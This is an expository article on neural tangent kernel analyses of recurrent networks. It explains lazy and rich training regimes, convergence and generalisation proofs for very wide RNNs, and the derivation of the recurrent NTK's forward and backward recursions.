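# Neural tangent kernel analyses of recurrent networks and their limits compared with feature-learning theories

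## Recurrent networks and the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a mathematical description of how a neural network learns. A neural network computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly adjusting every weight in the direction that reduces the error on a set of examples. With millions of interacting weights, this process is usually too complex to follow exactly. In 2018, three researchers proved that it becomes simple when the network is extremely wide, because each weight hardly changes and the whole network behaves like a linear model.

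Recurrent networks process sequences such as speech, music or text. Theorists soon extended the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to them and obtained explicit formulas, but the resulting theory may not describe the recurrent networks that people actually train. In the NTK limit, the weights hardly move, so a network keeps roughly the internal representation it had when its weights were random. There is a good deal of evidence that trained sequence models build new representations. The theorems about the NTK and those about feature learning don't contradict each other, because they take different limits.

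### A network that reads one step at a time

A recurrent network takes a sequence of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and carries a vector $h_t$, the hidden state, from each time step to the next. The simple version, which Alemohammad, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernel*, take as their starting point, has the update rule

$$h_t = \phi(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b), \qquad f(x) = V h_T .$$

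Here $W$ holds the recurrent weights, $U$ the input weights and $b$ a constant offset (the bias). The function $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinearity, such as the hyperbolic tangent, applied to each entry. The readout $V$ turns the last hidden state into the output. The width $n$ is the number of entries in $h_t$.

Write the rule out for a sequence of length three and the recurrence disappears:

$$h_1 = \phi(W h_0 + U x_1 + b), \quad h_2 = \phi(W h_1 + U x_2 + b), \quad h_3 = \phi(W h_2 + U x_3 + b).$$

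This is an ordinary deep network with three layers, except that each layer receives a new piece of input and all the layers share the same $W$, $U$ and $b$. Unrolled over 500 steps, the network has 500 layers but the same number of weights.

Weight sharing shows up in the gradient. Let $\delta_t$ be the derivative of a single output $f$ with respect to the argument of $\phi$ at step $t$. The chain rule gives

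$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial W} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\, h_{t-1}^\top, \qquad \delta_t = \phi'(\cdot) \odot W^\top \delta_{t+1},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. One matrix collects a contribution from every time step. To reach an early step, the signal $\delta$ has to pass through $W^\top$ and $\phi'$ once for each step in between, and over a long sequence that repeated product usually shrinks towards zero and occasionally explodes. As Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, explain, the trouble is partly one of proportion: the effect of distant inputs becomes exponentially small beside the effect of recent ones.

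Gates are the standard remedy. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current input and the previous hidden state, that multiplies some other signal. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a separate memory $c_t$ and updates it by

$$c_t = F_t \odot c_{t-1} + I_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = O_t \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

with a forget gate $F_t$, an input gate $I_t$, an output gate $O_t$ and proposed new content $\tilde c_t$. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced as a simpler alternative, has no separate memory:

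$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t .$$

The update gate $z_t$ sets how much of the state to replace, and the reset gate sets how much of the old state enters the proposal $\tilde h_t$. The version above follows Chung and colleagues; Cho and colleagues swap $z_t$ and $1-z_t$. Both gated designs update the state with a sum, so they can keep old content and add to it, whereas the simple network overwrites its state at every step. When the gate stays near "keep", this sum gives the gradient a direct path back through time, on which it barely shrinks.

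Gates can make a large difference. Chung and colleagues trained all three kinds of unit on raw speech in sequences of 8,000 samples, with about 169,000 weights each, and measured the average negative log-probability on test data, where lower is better. The simple network scored 7.62, the LSTM 1.26 and the GRU 0.88. The three scored similarly on four music datasets, and the simple network did best on one of them. So gates matter most when the sequences are long and hard, but the cleanest kernel results concern the simple network.

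### The kernel

Take any network with a single output $f(x)$ and weights $\theta$. Its empirical NTK is the inner product of two output gradients,

$$\hat\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x').$$

If the gradients at $x$ and $x'$ point the same way, a weight change that raises the output at $x$ also raises it at $x'$. If they are perpendicular, a small training step on one input has almost no effect on the output at the other.

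The equation for learning follows in two lines. Suppose the training set has inputs $x_i$ and targets $y_i$, and the loss is $\tfrac12\sum_i (f(x_i) - y_i)^2$. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, moves the weights according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\tau} = -\eta \sum_i \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)\, \nabla_\theta f(x_i),$$

where $\tau$ is training time (the letter $t$ already counts steps in the sequence) and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The output at any input $x$ changes at the rate $\nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot d\theta/d\tau$, so

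$$\frac{df(x)}{d\tau} = -\eta \sum_i \hat\Theta_\tau(x, x_i)\,\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big).$$

The only approximation here is that the steps are small. The equation holds at any width and for recurrent networks as well as others. It is not yet very useful, because $\hat\Theta_\tau$ depends on the weights, which change during training.

Now suppose the kernel stays put, at some fixed $\Theta$. Collect the training errors $f(x_i) - y_i$ into a vector $r$ and the kernel values on the training set into a matrix $\Theta$. The equation becomes $dr/d\tau = -\eta\Theta r$, which is linear, with solution $r(\tau) = e^{-\eta\Theta\tau} r(0)$. Each eigenvector of $\Theta$ is then a pattern of errors that decays on its own schedule, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. Putting this back into the equation for $f(x)$ and integrating gives the prediction at a new input:

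$$f_\tau(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta\Theta\tau}\big)\big(y - f_0(X)\big),$$

where $X$ stands for all the training inputs. As $\tau$ grows the exponential vanishes. If the network's output was zero at the start, what remains is $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1} y$, which is the formula for kernel regression with no regularisation. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, choosing the weighting so that the sum matches the targets. A network with a constant kernel, trained to the end, is that method, with a notion of similarity that its architecture and initial weights dictate.

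There is an equivalent picture in terms of weights. The linearised model is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network around its starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

The linearized network is linear in the weights but nonlinear in the input. Its features of $x$ are the entries of the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, which are fixed before training starts. Training only changes how these features are weighted.

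### A theorem about a limit

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. Their theorem covers fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. The weights start as independent Gaussian draws, and the signal each layer passes on is scaled by $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the layer's width. In a finite network, the kernel at initialisation depends on the random draw. As the hidden layers grow to infinite width one after another, with the data fixed, it converges to a deterministic function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. The kernel then doesn't change over any fixed period of training in which the total error signal stays bounded. This second result also requires a smooth nonlinearity with a bounded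 second derivative, an assumption that Jacot and colleagues suspected was needed only for their proof.

Because of the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$, the network can fit its targets while each weight moves by a vanishing amount, as a rough count for the readout shows. The output is a sum over $n$ units, and its derivative with respect to each readout weight is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. If each of these weights moves by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, the output changes by $n \times 1/\sqrt{n} \times 1/\sqrt{n}$, which is of order one.

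The limiting kernel has a recursive formula, layer by layer, and its shape is informative:

$$\Theta^{(L+1)}(x,x') = \Theta^{(L)}(x,x')\,\dot\Sigma^{(L+1)}(x,x') + \Sigma^{(L+1)}(x,x').$$

$\Sigma$ is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, the covariance of the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights. $\dot\Sigma$ is the corresponding average for the derivative of the nonlinearity. The last term is the readout's contribution to learning, and the first is the contribution of all the layers below. If only the readout is trained, only the NNGP kernel remains. The NTK therefore includes learning in the lower layers, even though no individual hidden unit changes noticeably in the infinite-width limit.

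Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, gave a convergence rate for this result. If the hidden layers have equal width $n$, the limiting kernel's smallest eigenvalue on the training data is positive, and the learning rate is below an explicit threshold, then the outputs of the network and its linearised model differ by order $1/\sqrt{n}$ throughout training, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. In experiments with networks of ordinary size, a five-hidden-layer network of width 2,048 trained on 256 images closely followed its linearised model. So did a convolutional network with 1,024 channels trained on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification benchmark.

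However, the equivalence with kernel regression is proved for the limit of infinite width, and the kernel of a finite network changes during training. Jacot and colleagues saw it "inflate" after 200 training steps at width 500, though the effect had nearly disappeared at width 10,000. Lee and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linearised model grows with the size of the training set. The theorems also fix the data and the depth before sending the width to infinity. A recurrent network's depth is the length of its sequence, so applying the result to long sequences relies quite heavily on that order. Neither theorem covered recurrent networks, and although Lee and colleagues expected their results to extend to them, they tested none. Alemohammad and colleagues introduced the recurrent neural tangent kernel in 2020.

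### Lazy and rich

It is tempting to conclude that width is what makes a network linear. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that the real cause is scale, and that width brings it in by the back door. They call training *lazy* when the network and its linearised model stay close until training stops. For squared loss, they derive a test for it by asking whether one small step reduces the loss by a much larger fraction than it changes the gradient of the output. The answer is yes when

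$$\kappa = \|f_0 - y\| \, \frac{\|D^2 f\|}{\|D f\|^2} \ll 1,$$

with $Df$ and $D^2f$ the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at initialisation. Multiply the output by a large constant $\alpha$, while keeping the initial output near zero, and $\kappa$ falls like $1/\alpha$. Almost any smooth model becomes lazy this way, whatever its width. At the other end is the rich regime, or feature learning, in which the kernel changes during training and the hidden activities come to reflect the task.

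A model with two weights is enough to see both. Let $f = ab - s^2$, start at $a = b = s$, and train it to output 1. Subtracting $s^2$ makes the initial output zero whatever the scale $s$. The gradient of $f$ is $(b, a)$, so the kernel is the single number $a^2 + b^2$. Under gradient flow

$$\frac{da}{d\tau} = (1-f)\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{d\tau} = (1-f)\,a,$$

and therefore $a^2 - b^2$ never changes (its derivative is $2ab(1-f) - 2ab(1-f) = 0$). The two weights start equal, so they stay equal, and training must end where $a^2 = 1 + s^2$. The linearised model, $s(a-s) + s(b-s)$, ends instead at $a = b = s + 1/(2s)$. With $\eta = 1$, the numbers are:

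| | $s = 10$ | $s = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 10.05 | 1.005 |
| Final weights, linearised model | 10.05 | 5.1 |
| Kernel at the start | 200 | 0.02 |
| Kernel at the end | 202 | 2.02 |
| $\kappa$ at the start | 0.005 | 50 |
| Time to reach $f = 0.5$ | 0.0035 | 2.3 |
| Time to reach $f = 0.5$, linearised model | 0.0035 | 34.7 |

The same model with the same target trains differently depending on its starting scale $s$. At $s = 10$ the weights change by 0.5% and the kernel by 1%, so the model is practically indistinguishable from its linearisation. At $s = 0.1$ the weights grow tenfold and the kernel a hundredfold, and the linearisation fails. Putting its final weights into the true model gives an output of 26, where the target is 1. The lazy model ($s = 10$) approaches the target at a steady exponential rate, while the rich model ($s = 0.1$) stays on a plateau near zero, speeds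 up as its kernel grows, and then levels off.

An infinitely wide network can be lazy or learn features, depending on how it is scaled. In a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units, the output is the sum of the units' contributions times a factor. If that factor is $1/\sqrt{m}$ and the contributions average to zero at the start, Chizat and colleagues show that $\kappa$ goes to zero as $m$ grows, and the network becomes lazy. With a factor of $1/m$, their bound on $\kappa$ no longer vanishes, and the infinitely wide network still moves its weights and learns features. The NTK theorem uses the first factor. The maximal update parametrisation (µP), a later rule for scaling weights and learning rates, extends the second approach to deep networks.

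The toy model has one output and one target, so both versions end up with the right answer. With more inputs than examples, they would reach different solutions. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) solved a related model with many inputs, a linear predictor whose coefficients are differences of squared weights. Many settings of the coefficients fit the data perfectly. Training from large weights finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, as a kernel method does. Training from tiny weights finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours solutions that use few inputs. No kernel method can reproduce this bias. If only $r$ of $d$ inputs matter, the number of examples needed grows like $r \log d$ for the rich solution and like $d$ for the lazy one. Moderately large initial weights are enough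 to reach the lazy limit, but the rich limit may require exponentially small ones, so a real network may well fall between the two.

Networks in the lazy regime have performed poorly on real images. Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two standard image networks on CIFAR-10, once in the usual way and once with the output scaled up by ten million to force linearity. Scaling reduced test accuracy from 89.7% to 61.7% for one network and from 91.0% to 56.7% for the other. Older methods with fixed, hand-designed or random features reach 82% to 84%. The linearised networks also failed to fit their own training data, with training accuracies of 61.0% and 55.0%. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned linear problem, so some of the gap reflects poor optimisation rather than a limit of kernels. The results do show that these networks are far from lazy when trained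 in the usual way.

Lazy training also seems to occur in practice. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) treat the linearised network as unrealistic because it doesn't learn features, but they also point to evidence that fine-tuning a language model happens close to the linear regime. The task may matter as much as the scale. In their review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022) describe a comparison of recurrent networks trained on different cognitive tasks. The networks formed structured, task-specific representations when the same stimulus required different responses in different contexts. On the other tasks, their representations looked random, much as a lazy network's would.

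Recurrent networks are awkward for both descriptions. Their depth grows with the length of the sequence, they apply every weight at every step, and people usually want them to retain information in the hidden state. The question is whether recurrent networks trained on sequences are better described by a fixed kernel, with a trained readout of frozen features, or by a hidden state that training reshapes.

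## Proofs that very wide recurrent networks can be trained, from 2018

In 2018 it was not clear why gradient descent can train a recurrent network. The loss is a non-convex function of the weights, so gradient descent, which only moves downhill, could get stuck at a poor local minimum. In practice it rarely does, and large networks can fit even random labels.

Recurrence makes this harder to explain, because the gradient passes through the same matrix $W$ at every step. Over 1,000 steps, stretching the gradient by 1% per step multiplies it by about 21,000, and shrinking it by 1% per step leaves about 0.00004 of it. Hardt, Ma and Recht had proved convergence for linear recurrent networks, but the nonlinear case was open.

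### Fitting any set of targets

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *On the Convergence Rate of Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent succeeds in training a recurrent network if the network is wide enough. They studied the simple recurrent network with the ReLU nonlinearity $\phi(z) = \max(z, 0)$, an output at every time step and squared loss. The weights start as Gaussian draws, with variance $2/n$ for $W$ and $U$. Only $W$ is trained, while $U$ and $V$ keep their initial values.

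The training set has $N$ sequences of length $T$. The targets can be anything, but the first inputs of any two sequences must differ by at least some $\gamma > 0$. Some condition like this is necessary, because a network gives the same output for two sequences whose inputs have been identical so far.

Under these conditions, any network wider than a fixed polynomial in $N$, $T$, the output dimension $d$, $1/\gamma$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ reaches training loss $\varepsilon$ with high probability over the initial weights. The number of steps is of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ times another polynomial in $N$, $T$ and $d$.

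The proof works inside a small ball around the initial $W$, with a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ (times a polynomial in the other quantities). Write $\mathcal L$ for the loss. Everywhere in this ball, with high probability,

$$\frac{\gamma n}{P}\,\mathcal L(W) \;\le\; \|\nabla \mathcal L(W)\|^2 \;\le\; P n\, \mathcal L(W),$$

where $P$ is a polynomial in $N$, $T$, $d$ and $\log n$. The left inequality rules out bad stopping points, since the gradient can only vanish where the loss is zero. It is also a statement about the empirical NTK. For squared loss $\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2 = r^\top \hat\Theta\, r$, where $r$ is the vector of training errors, so the bound holds whenever the smallest eigenvalue of $\hat\Theta$ is large enough.

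A large gradient is not enough if the loss curves sharply, and ReLU has a kink, so the usual smoothness bounds fail. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove a substitute:

$$\mathcal L(W+\Delta) \le \mathcal L(W) + \langle \nabla\mathcal L(W), \Delta\rangle + Q\,n^{1/3}\sqrt{\mathcal L(W)}\,\|\Delta\| + P n \|\Delta\|^2 .$$

The third term pays for the units that switch on or off during the step, and $Q$ is a polynomial like $P$ that also involves $1/\gamma$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Now take a gradient step, $\Delta = -\eta\nabla\mathcal L$, and put in the bounds on the gradient:

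$$\mathcal L_{\text{new}} \le \mathcal L\,\Big(1 - \frac{\eta\gamma n}{P} + \eta\, Q\sqrt P\, n^{5/6} + \eta^2 P^2 n^2\Big).$$

With $\eta = \gamma/(4P^3 n)$, the useful term is $\gamma^2/(4P^4)$ and the last term is a quarter of that. The middle term shrinks like $n^{-1/6}$, so it is negligible when the network is wide enough. Each step then removes at least a fixed fraction of the loss, as it would for a smooth, strongly convex function.

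All of this holds only inside the ball, so the proof must show that the weights stay there. Each step has length at most $\eta\sqrt{Pn\mathcal L}$. The loss falls geometrically, so the step lengths add up to order $1/\sqrt n$, which fits inside the ball. The $n^2$ entries of $W$ start at a size of about $\sqrt{2/n}$, so a typical entry changes by a fraction of order $1/n$.

### Using the same matrix at every step

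Each layer of a feedforward network has its own random matrix, independent of the signal entering it. For a fixed vector $z$, $Wz$ is about $\sqrt2$ times as long as $z$, and ReLU zeroes about half of the entries, which brings the length back to about that of $z$. In a recurrent network the hidden state depends on $W$ after one step, so this argument no longer applies. A worst-case bound doesn't help either, because a square random matrix stretches some directions by a factor well over 1, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps $T$.

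Allen-Zhu and colleagues get around this by splitting each hidden state into two parts. One part lies in the directions that $W$ has already acted on, across all training sequences and earlier steps. The other part is new, and $W$ acts on it like a freshly drawn random matrix. There are at most $NT$ old directions, far fewer than $n$, so $W$ restricted to them is a tall matrix that stretches vectors by at most slightly more than $\sqrt2$. The new part always has length at least about $1/T^2$. Hidden states therefore keep a length between $1/2$ and order $T$, and sequences that differ at the start stay distinguishable to the end.

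The same kind of argument gives other bounds that are also polynomial in $T$. The backward products grow at most like $T^3$, and a change in $W$ shifts a hidden state by at most on the order of $T^9$ times the size of the change. The exponents are loose, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the backward products may be bounded by a constant.

The required width is far beyond anything practical. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2024) puts the exponents in such proofs as high as 100, which, taken literally, would mean $10^{100}$ units for ten training sequences. Allen-Zhu and colleagues suggest that the width is so large because the proof needs the gradient bound to hold at every point of the ball, while training only visits the points along one path.

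This extreme width also puts the network in the lazy regime. For any $W$ in the ball, the hidden states differ from their initial values by order $1/\sqrt n$, and at most about $n^{2/3}$ of the $n$ units switch on or off at a given step. Ignoring the polynomial factors, that is 10,000 units in a million. The theorem therefore shows that a network can fit its training data with almost exactly the features it had at random initialisation. It doesn't show that narrower networks succeed in the same way. Because the targets can be random, fitting them doesn't imply accuracy on new sequences.

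### Learning sums of functions of single inputs

Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *Can SGD Learn Recurrent Neural Networks with Provable Generalization?*, took up accuracy on new data. They kept the same network, again training only $W$, and asked which targets it can learn from a reasonable number of examples. Their answer is any target in which each coordinate of the output at step $j$ has the form

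$$F_j(x) = \sum_{i<j}\,\sum_{r=1}^{p} \Phi_{i\to j,r}\big(\langle w_{i\to j,r},\, x_i\rangle\big),$$

with smooth functions $\Phi$ and unit vectors $w$. Each earlier input passes through its own small network, and the results are added up. The functions can differ for every pair of positions, so a word can contribute one thing as the first word of a sentence and another as the third. But the contribution of one input can't depend on the value of another. In a target of this kind, "good" adds the same amount whether or not the word before it was "not".

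If the $\Phi$ are polynomials of fixed degree, the number of examples needed is $p^2/\varepsilon^2$ times a polynomial in $T$, $d$ and $\log n$. With that many examples, the expected loss on new data, averaged over the training run, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the loss of the best function in the class. For functions such as the sine or the hyperbolic tangent, the number of examples grows like $T^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$, which is slightly worse than polynomial. It depends on the width only through the width's logarithm, so a much wider network needs only slightly more examples.

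The proof relies throughout on the linearised model, whose error near the initial weights shrinks like $n^{-1/6}$. Allen-Zhu and Li construct a weight change $W^*$ of order $1/\sqrt n$ for which the linearised change in output matches the target. They then show that stochastic gradient descent does about as well as $W^*$. The learnable class consists of functions that the frozen random features can already express.

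The construction stores a different function for every pair of positions in a single matrix by using, for step $i$, only the units whose recurrent input at that step is very close to zero. A small external input can switch these units on or off, but not the others. Hidden states at different steps point in fairly different directions, so a unit with input near zero at one step is not much more likely to have input near zero at another. Each step therefore gets a mostly separate group of sensitive units.

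This works only if the inputs are tiny. The sequence starts with a fixed vector of length 1, and every later input has length $\varepsilon_x$, which must shrink as the target's complexity or the required accuracy increases. With inputs this small, the hidden state is nearly the same for every sequence, and the backward signals are close to constants. The recurrent network then acts like a sum of separate two-layer networks, one for each time step. This makes the proof possible and explains why the target class contains only sums.

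### Larger inputs and joint functions

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Provable Generalization of Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed the tiny-input condition by working with the kernel matrix directly. They studied binary classification with a single output at the end of the sequence. The number of examples needed depends on $\tilde y^\top H^{-1}\tilde y$, where $H$ is the NTK matrix on the training data and $\tilde y$ holds the target function's values. This quantity is small when the target lies along eigenvectors of $H$ with large eigenvalues, which are the patterns a lazy network learns fastest. Alemohammad and colleagues had already found the limiting kernel in closed form, but this proof needed only a lower bound on $H$.

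Long sequences are again the difficulty, because the overlap between the gradients for two different sequences is a product with one factor per time step. A simple estimate gives a lower bound of $1/2$ for each factor, and so only $2^{-T}$ for the product, which is too small to be useful. Wang and colleagues noticed that in a random ReLU network the hidden states of any two sequences become more and more parallel over time. The same units are then active for both, the factors approach 1, and the relevant part of the product falls only like $1/T^4$.

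The inputs are still weak in one sense, because the theorems start the input weights $U$ with variance $2/(T^3 n)$, although the paper's pseudocode gives $2/n$. With the smaller value and $T = 100$, an input of length 1 adds a vector of length about 0.0014 to a recurrent signal of length around 1. But input size is no longer tied to the difficulty of the target, a link that made the earlier condition awkward.

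The new theorem also covers functions that combine inputs from several time steps, such as $\psi(\langle\beta, [x_{t_1}, \dots, x_{t_k}]\rangle)$. For $k=2$ and $\psi(z) = z^2$, this contains the product of a term in $x_{t_1}$ and a term in $x_{t_2}$, which no sum of single-input functions can produce. The complexity bound grows exponentially with either the number of inputs $k$ or the distance between the first and last of them, whichever gives the smaller bound. The guarantee is therefore useful for two inputs at opposite ends of a long sequence, but useless for a function that mixes most of the sequence's inputs.

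Even in favourable cases, the bound on the number of examples is very large. For the square of one projection of a single input, it grows like $T^9$ in the sequence length $T$, or roughly $10^{18}$ examples for a sequence of 100 steps. This is an upper bound, and the real requirement is probably much smaller, but a guarantee that is "polynomial in the sequence length" is much weaker than it sounds. Wang and colleagues list the reliance on NTK linearisation and the absence of gates as limitations.

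### Narrower networks

Cayci and Eryilmaz brought the width down to something a computer could hold. In their network, the matrix $W$ is diagonal, so each unit feeds back only to itself:

$$h_t^{(i)} = \phi\big(w_i\, h_{t-1}^{(i)} + u_i\cdot x_t\big).$$

The nonlinearity is smooth and bounded, like the hyperbolic tangent. To reach training error $\varepsilon$, the width has to grow like $\log(N)/\varepsilon^2$, times a factor that depends on the sequence length. Doubling the number of training sequences, $N$, adds only a small constant to the required width.

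The improvement comes from restricting the targets. Allen-Zhu and colleagues allow any targets, so their network has to be wide enough to tell all $N$ sequences apart. Cayci and Eryilmaz assume that the targets come from a function the infinite-width kernel can represent with a bounded norm. Some good setting of the weights then exists close to the initial weights, and the proof shows that gradient descent moves towards it. Convergence is slower, with the error falling like one over the square root of the number of steps instead of exponentially. The result covers training error only.

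The main version of the method enforces lazy training by projecting every unit's weights back to within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ of their initial values after each step. A version without this projection also converges, but its required width grows like $1/\varepsilon^3$.

The dependence on the sequence length $T$ has a sharp threshold. Suppose each $w_i$ starts at $\pm\alpha$, and the nonlinearity has maximum slope $\sigma_1$. If $\alpha\sigma_1$ is below 1, the width and number of training steps that the proof requires grow polynomially with $T$; otherwise they grow exponentially. The bounds contain the sum $1 + z + z^2 + \dots + z^{T-1}$, where $z$ is essentially $\alpha\sigma_1$. At $z = 0.9$ the sum never exceeds 10, but at $z = 1.1$ and $T = 100$ it is about 138,000. A diagonal matrix multiplies each unit by the same number at every time step, whereas a dense random matrix spreads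 the signal into new directions. Repeated multiplication by a factor below 1 shrinks the signal, so the network forgets its inputs quickly in the efficient case.

### A convergence theorem outside the lazy regime

Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures Beyond the NTK Regime*, proves convergence without requiring the weights to stay near their initial values. The theorem requires one layer to be wider than the number of training examples times the output dimension, but the other layers can be narrow. For almost every initialisation, gradient descent then reaches a region where the gradient is small. This is weaker than the 2018 result for recurrent networks, because a small gradient doesn't guarantee a small loss.

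The theorem does not directly cover recurrent networks. Its layers follow $u_{\ell+1} = u_\ell + \varphi_\ell(\theta_\ell; u_\ell)$, with separate weights $\theta_\ell$ in each layer, and the worked examples are feedforward, convolutional and attention layers. An unrolled recurrent network uses the same weights in every layer and takes in a new input at each one. The conditions on a layer are quite general, so a whole recurrent network with a smooth nonlinearity and a fixed sequence length could perhaps count as a single block, with a wide feedforward layer on top, though Wang doesn't work out this case. The wide layer would satisfy the condition that the proof needs, whatever the recurrent part had learned.

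## The tangent kernel of a simple recurrent network, 2020

Showing that the NTK matrix has no eigenvalue close to zero is enough to prove that a wide recurrent network trains successfully, but predicting which function the network learns requires the kernel itself. Alemohammad and colleagues derived this kernel for the simple recurrent network in 2020 and named it the recurrent neural tangent kernel (RNTK). If the output is computed from the last hidden state, the infinite-width kernel is the same whether the network uses the same weights at every step or new ones each time.

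### The forward recursion

The derivation starts from the simple network with the scales of its weights written out:

$$g_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b, \qquad h_t = \phi(g_t), \qquad f(x) = \frac{\sigma_v}{\sqrt n}\, v\cdot h_T .$$

The network applies its nonlinearity to the pre-activation vector $g_t$. Each input $x_t$ has $m$ entries. The weights start as independent Gaussians with variance $\sigma_w^2/n$ for $W$, $\sigma_u^2/m$ for $U$, $\sigma_b^2$ for $b$ and 1 for the readout $v$. Training updates a matrix $\omega$ whose entries start as standard Gaussians. The recurrent weights are $W = \sigma_w\omega/\sqrt n$, and $U$ and $b$ are parameterized likewise. This is the $1/\sqrt n$ scaling of the original NTK theorem.

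Now run two sequences through the same random network, $x$ with $T$ steps and $x'$ with $T'$ steps, and mark everything that belongs to the second with a prime. Let $\Sigma_{t,s}$ be the covariance between a unit's pre-activation at step $t$ of $x$ and the same unit's pre-activation at step $s$ of $x'$. It is the same for every unit, and it has three parts, one for each term in $g_t$. The bias contributes $\sigma_b^2$ and the inputs contribute $\sigma_u^2\, x_t\cdot x'_s/m$. The recurrent part contributes $\sigma_w^2\, h_{t-1}\cdot h'_{s-1}/n$, which is an average over $n$ units. At infinite width this average settles at its expected value, so

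$$\Sigma_{t,s} = \sigma_w^2\, A_{t-1,s-1} + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{m}\, x_t\cdot x'_s + \sigma_b^2, \qquad A_{t,s} = \mathbb E\big[\phi(z)\,\phi(z')\big].$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_{t,s}$. Their variances come from applying the same recursion to each sequence paired with itself. If the hidden state starts at zero, $A$ is zero whenever either index is 0. The output covariance, which is the NNGP kernel, is $\mathcal K = \sigma_v^2 A_{T,T'}$.

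This recursion treats $W$ as independent of $h_{t-1}$, although the two are dependent from the second step on. The proof justifies this by conditioning on everything $W$ has acted on so far and showing that the effect of the dependence vanishes as $n$ grows. The conditioning resembles the splitting that Allen-Zhu and colleagues used. The general theorem behind this step comes from Greg Yang, whose *Tensor Programs II* (2020) extended the approach to any architecture built from matrix multiplications and entrywise nonlinearities, and obtained the same recursions for the recurrent case.

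For ReLU the expectation has a closed form. If $z$ and $z'$ have variances $k$ and $k'$ and correlation $r$, then

$$A = \frac{\sqrt{kk'}}{2\pi}\Big(r(\pi - \arccos r) + \sqrt{1-r^2}\Big).$$

At $r=1$ this is $k/2$, so $\sigma_w = \sqrt2$ keeps the signal at a constant size when no new input arrives. At $r=0$ it is $\sqrt{kk'}/(2\pi)$, so two uncorrelated states have a correlation of about 0.32 after one step without input and 0.49 after two. Wang and colleagues used this drift towards parallel hidden states in their proof about generalisation.

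### The backward recursion

The kernel also needs the gradients. With $\delta_t$ again the derivative of the output with respect to $g_t$, and $\dot\phi$ the derivative of $\phi$, the backward pass is

$$\delta_T = \frac{\sigma_v}{\sqrt n}\, v\odot\dot\phi(g_T), \qquad \delta_t = \dot\phi(g_t)\odot W^\top\delta_{t+1}.$$

Let $\Pi_{t,s}$ be the limit of $\delta_t\cdot\delta'_s$ as $n$ grows, and define $B_{t,s} = \mathbb E[\dot\phi(z)\,\dot\phi(z')]$ with the same pair $(z,z')$ as before. For ReLU, $B = (\pi - \arccos r)/2\pi$. The recursion runs from the end of the sequence to the start:

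$$\Pi_{T,T'} = \sigma_v^2\, B_{T,T'}, \qquad \Pi_{t,s} = \sigma_w^2\, B_{t,s}\,\Pi_{t+1,s+1}.$$

This treats $W^\top$ in the backward pass as independent of the $W$ that produced the hidden states, although they contain the same weights. In some networks, this gives the wrong result. In Yang's example, every entry of $x$ is 1, and the units of a hidden layer $Wx$ are squared and then averaged with no random readout. The gradient at $x$ is $2W^\top W x$, whose entries have mean 2, but assuming independence gives 0. If a random zero-mean readout replaces the plain average, the true mean is also 0. Yang's sufficient condition is that the readout weights have mean zero, are independent of all other weights and appear nowhere else in the network. Any path that links $W$ to its own transpose then passes through the readout and averages to zero. The recurrent network above satisfies this condition.

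The independence holds only between the forward and backward uses of $W$. Repeated backward uses of $W^\top$ remain correlated, so the overlap $\delta_t\cdot\delta'_s$ can stay nonzero after many backward steps. Two vectors that pass through the same random matrix keep roughly the same angle between them.

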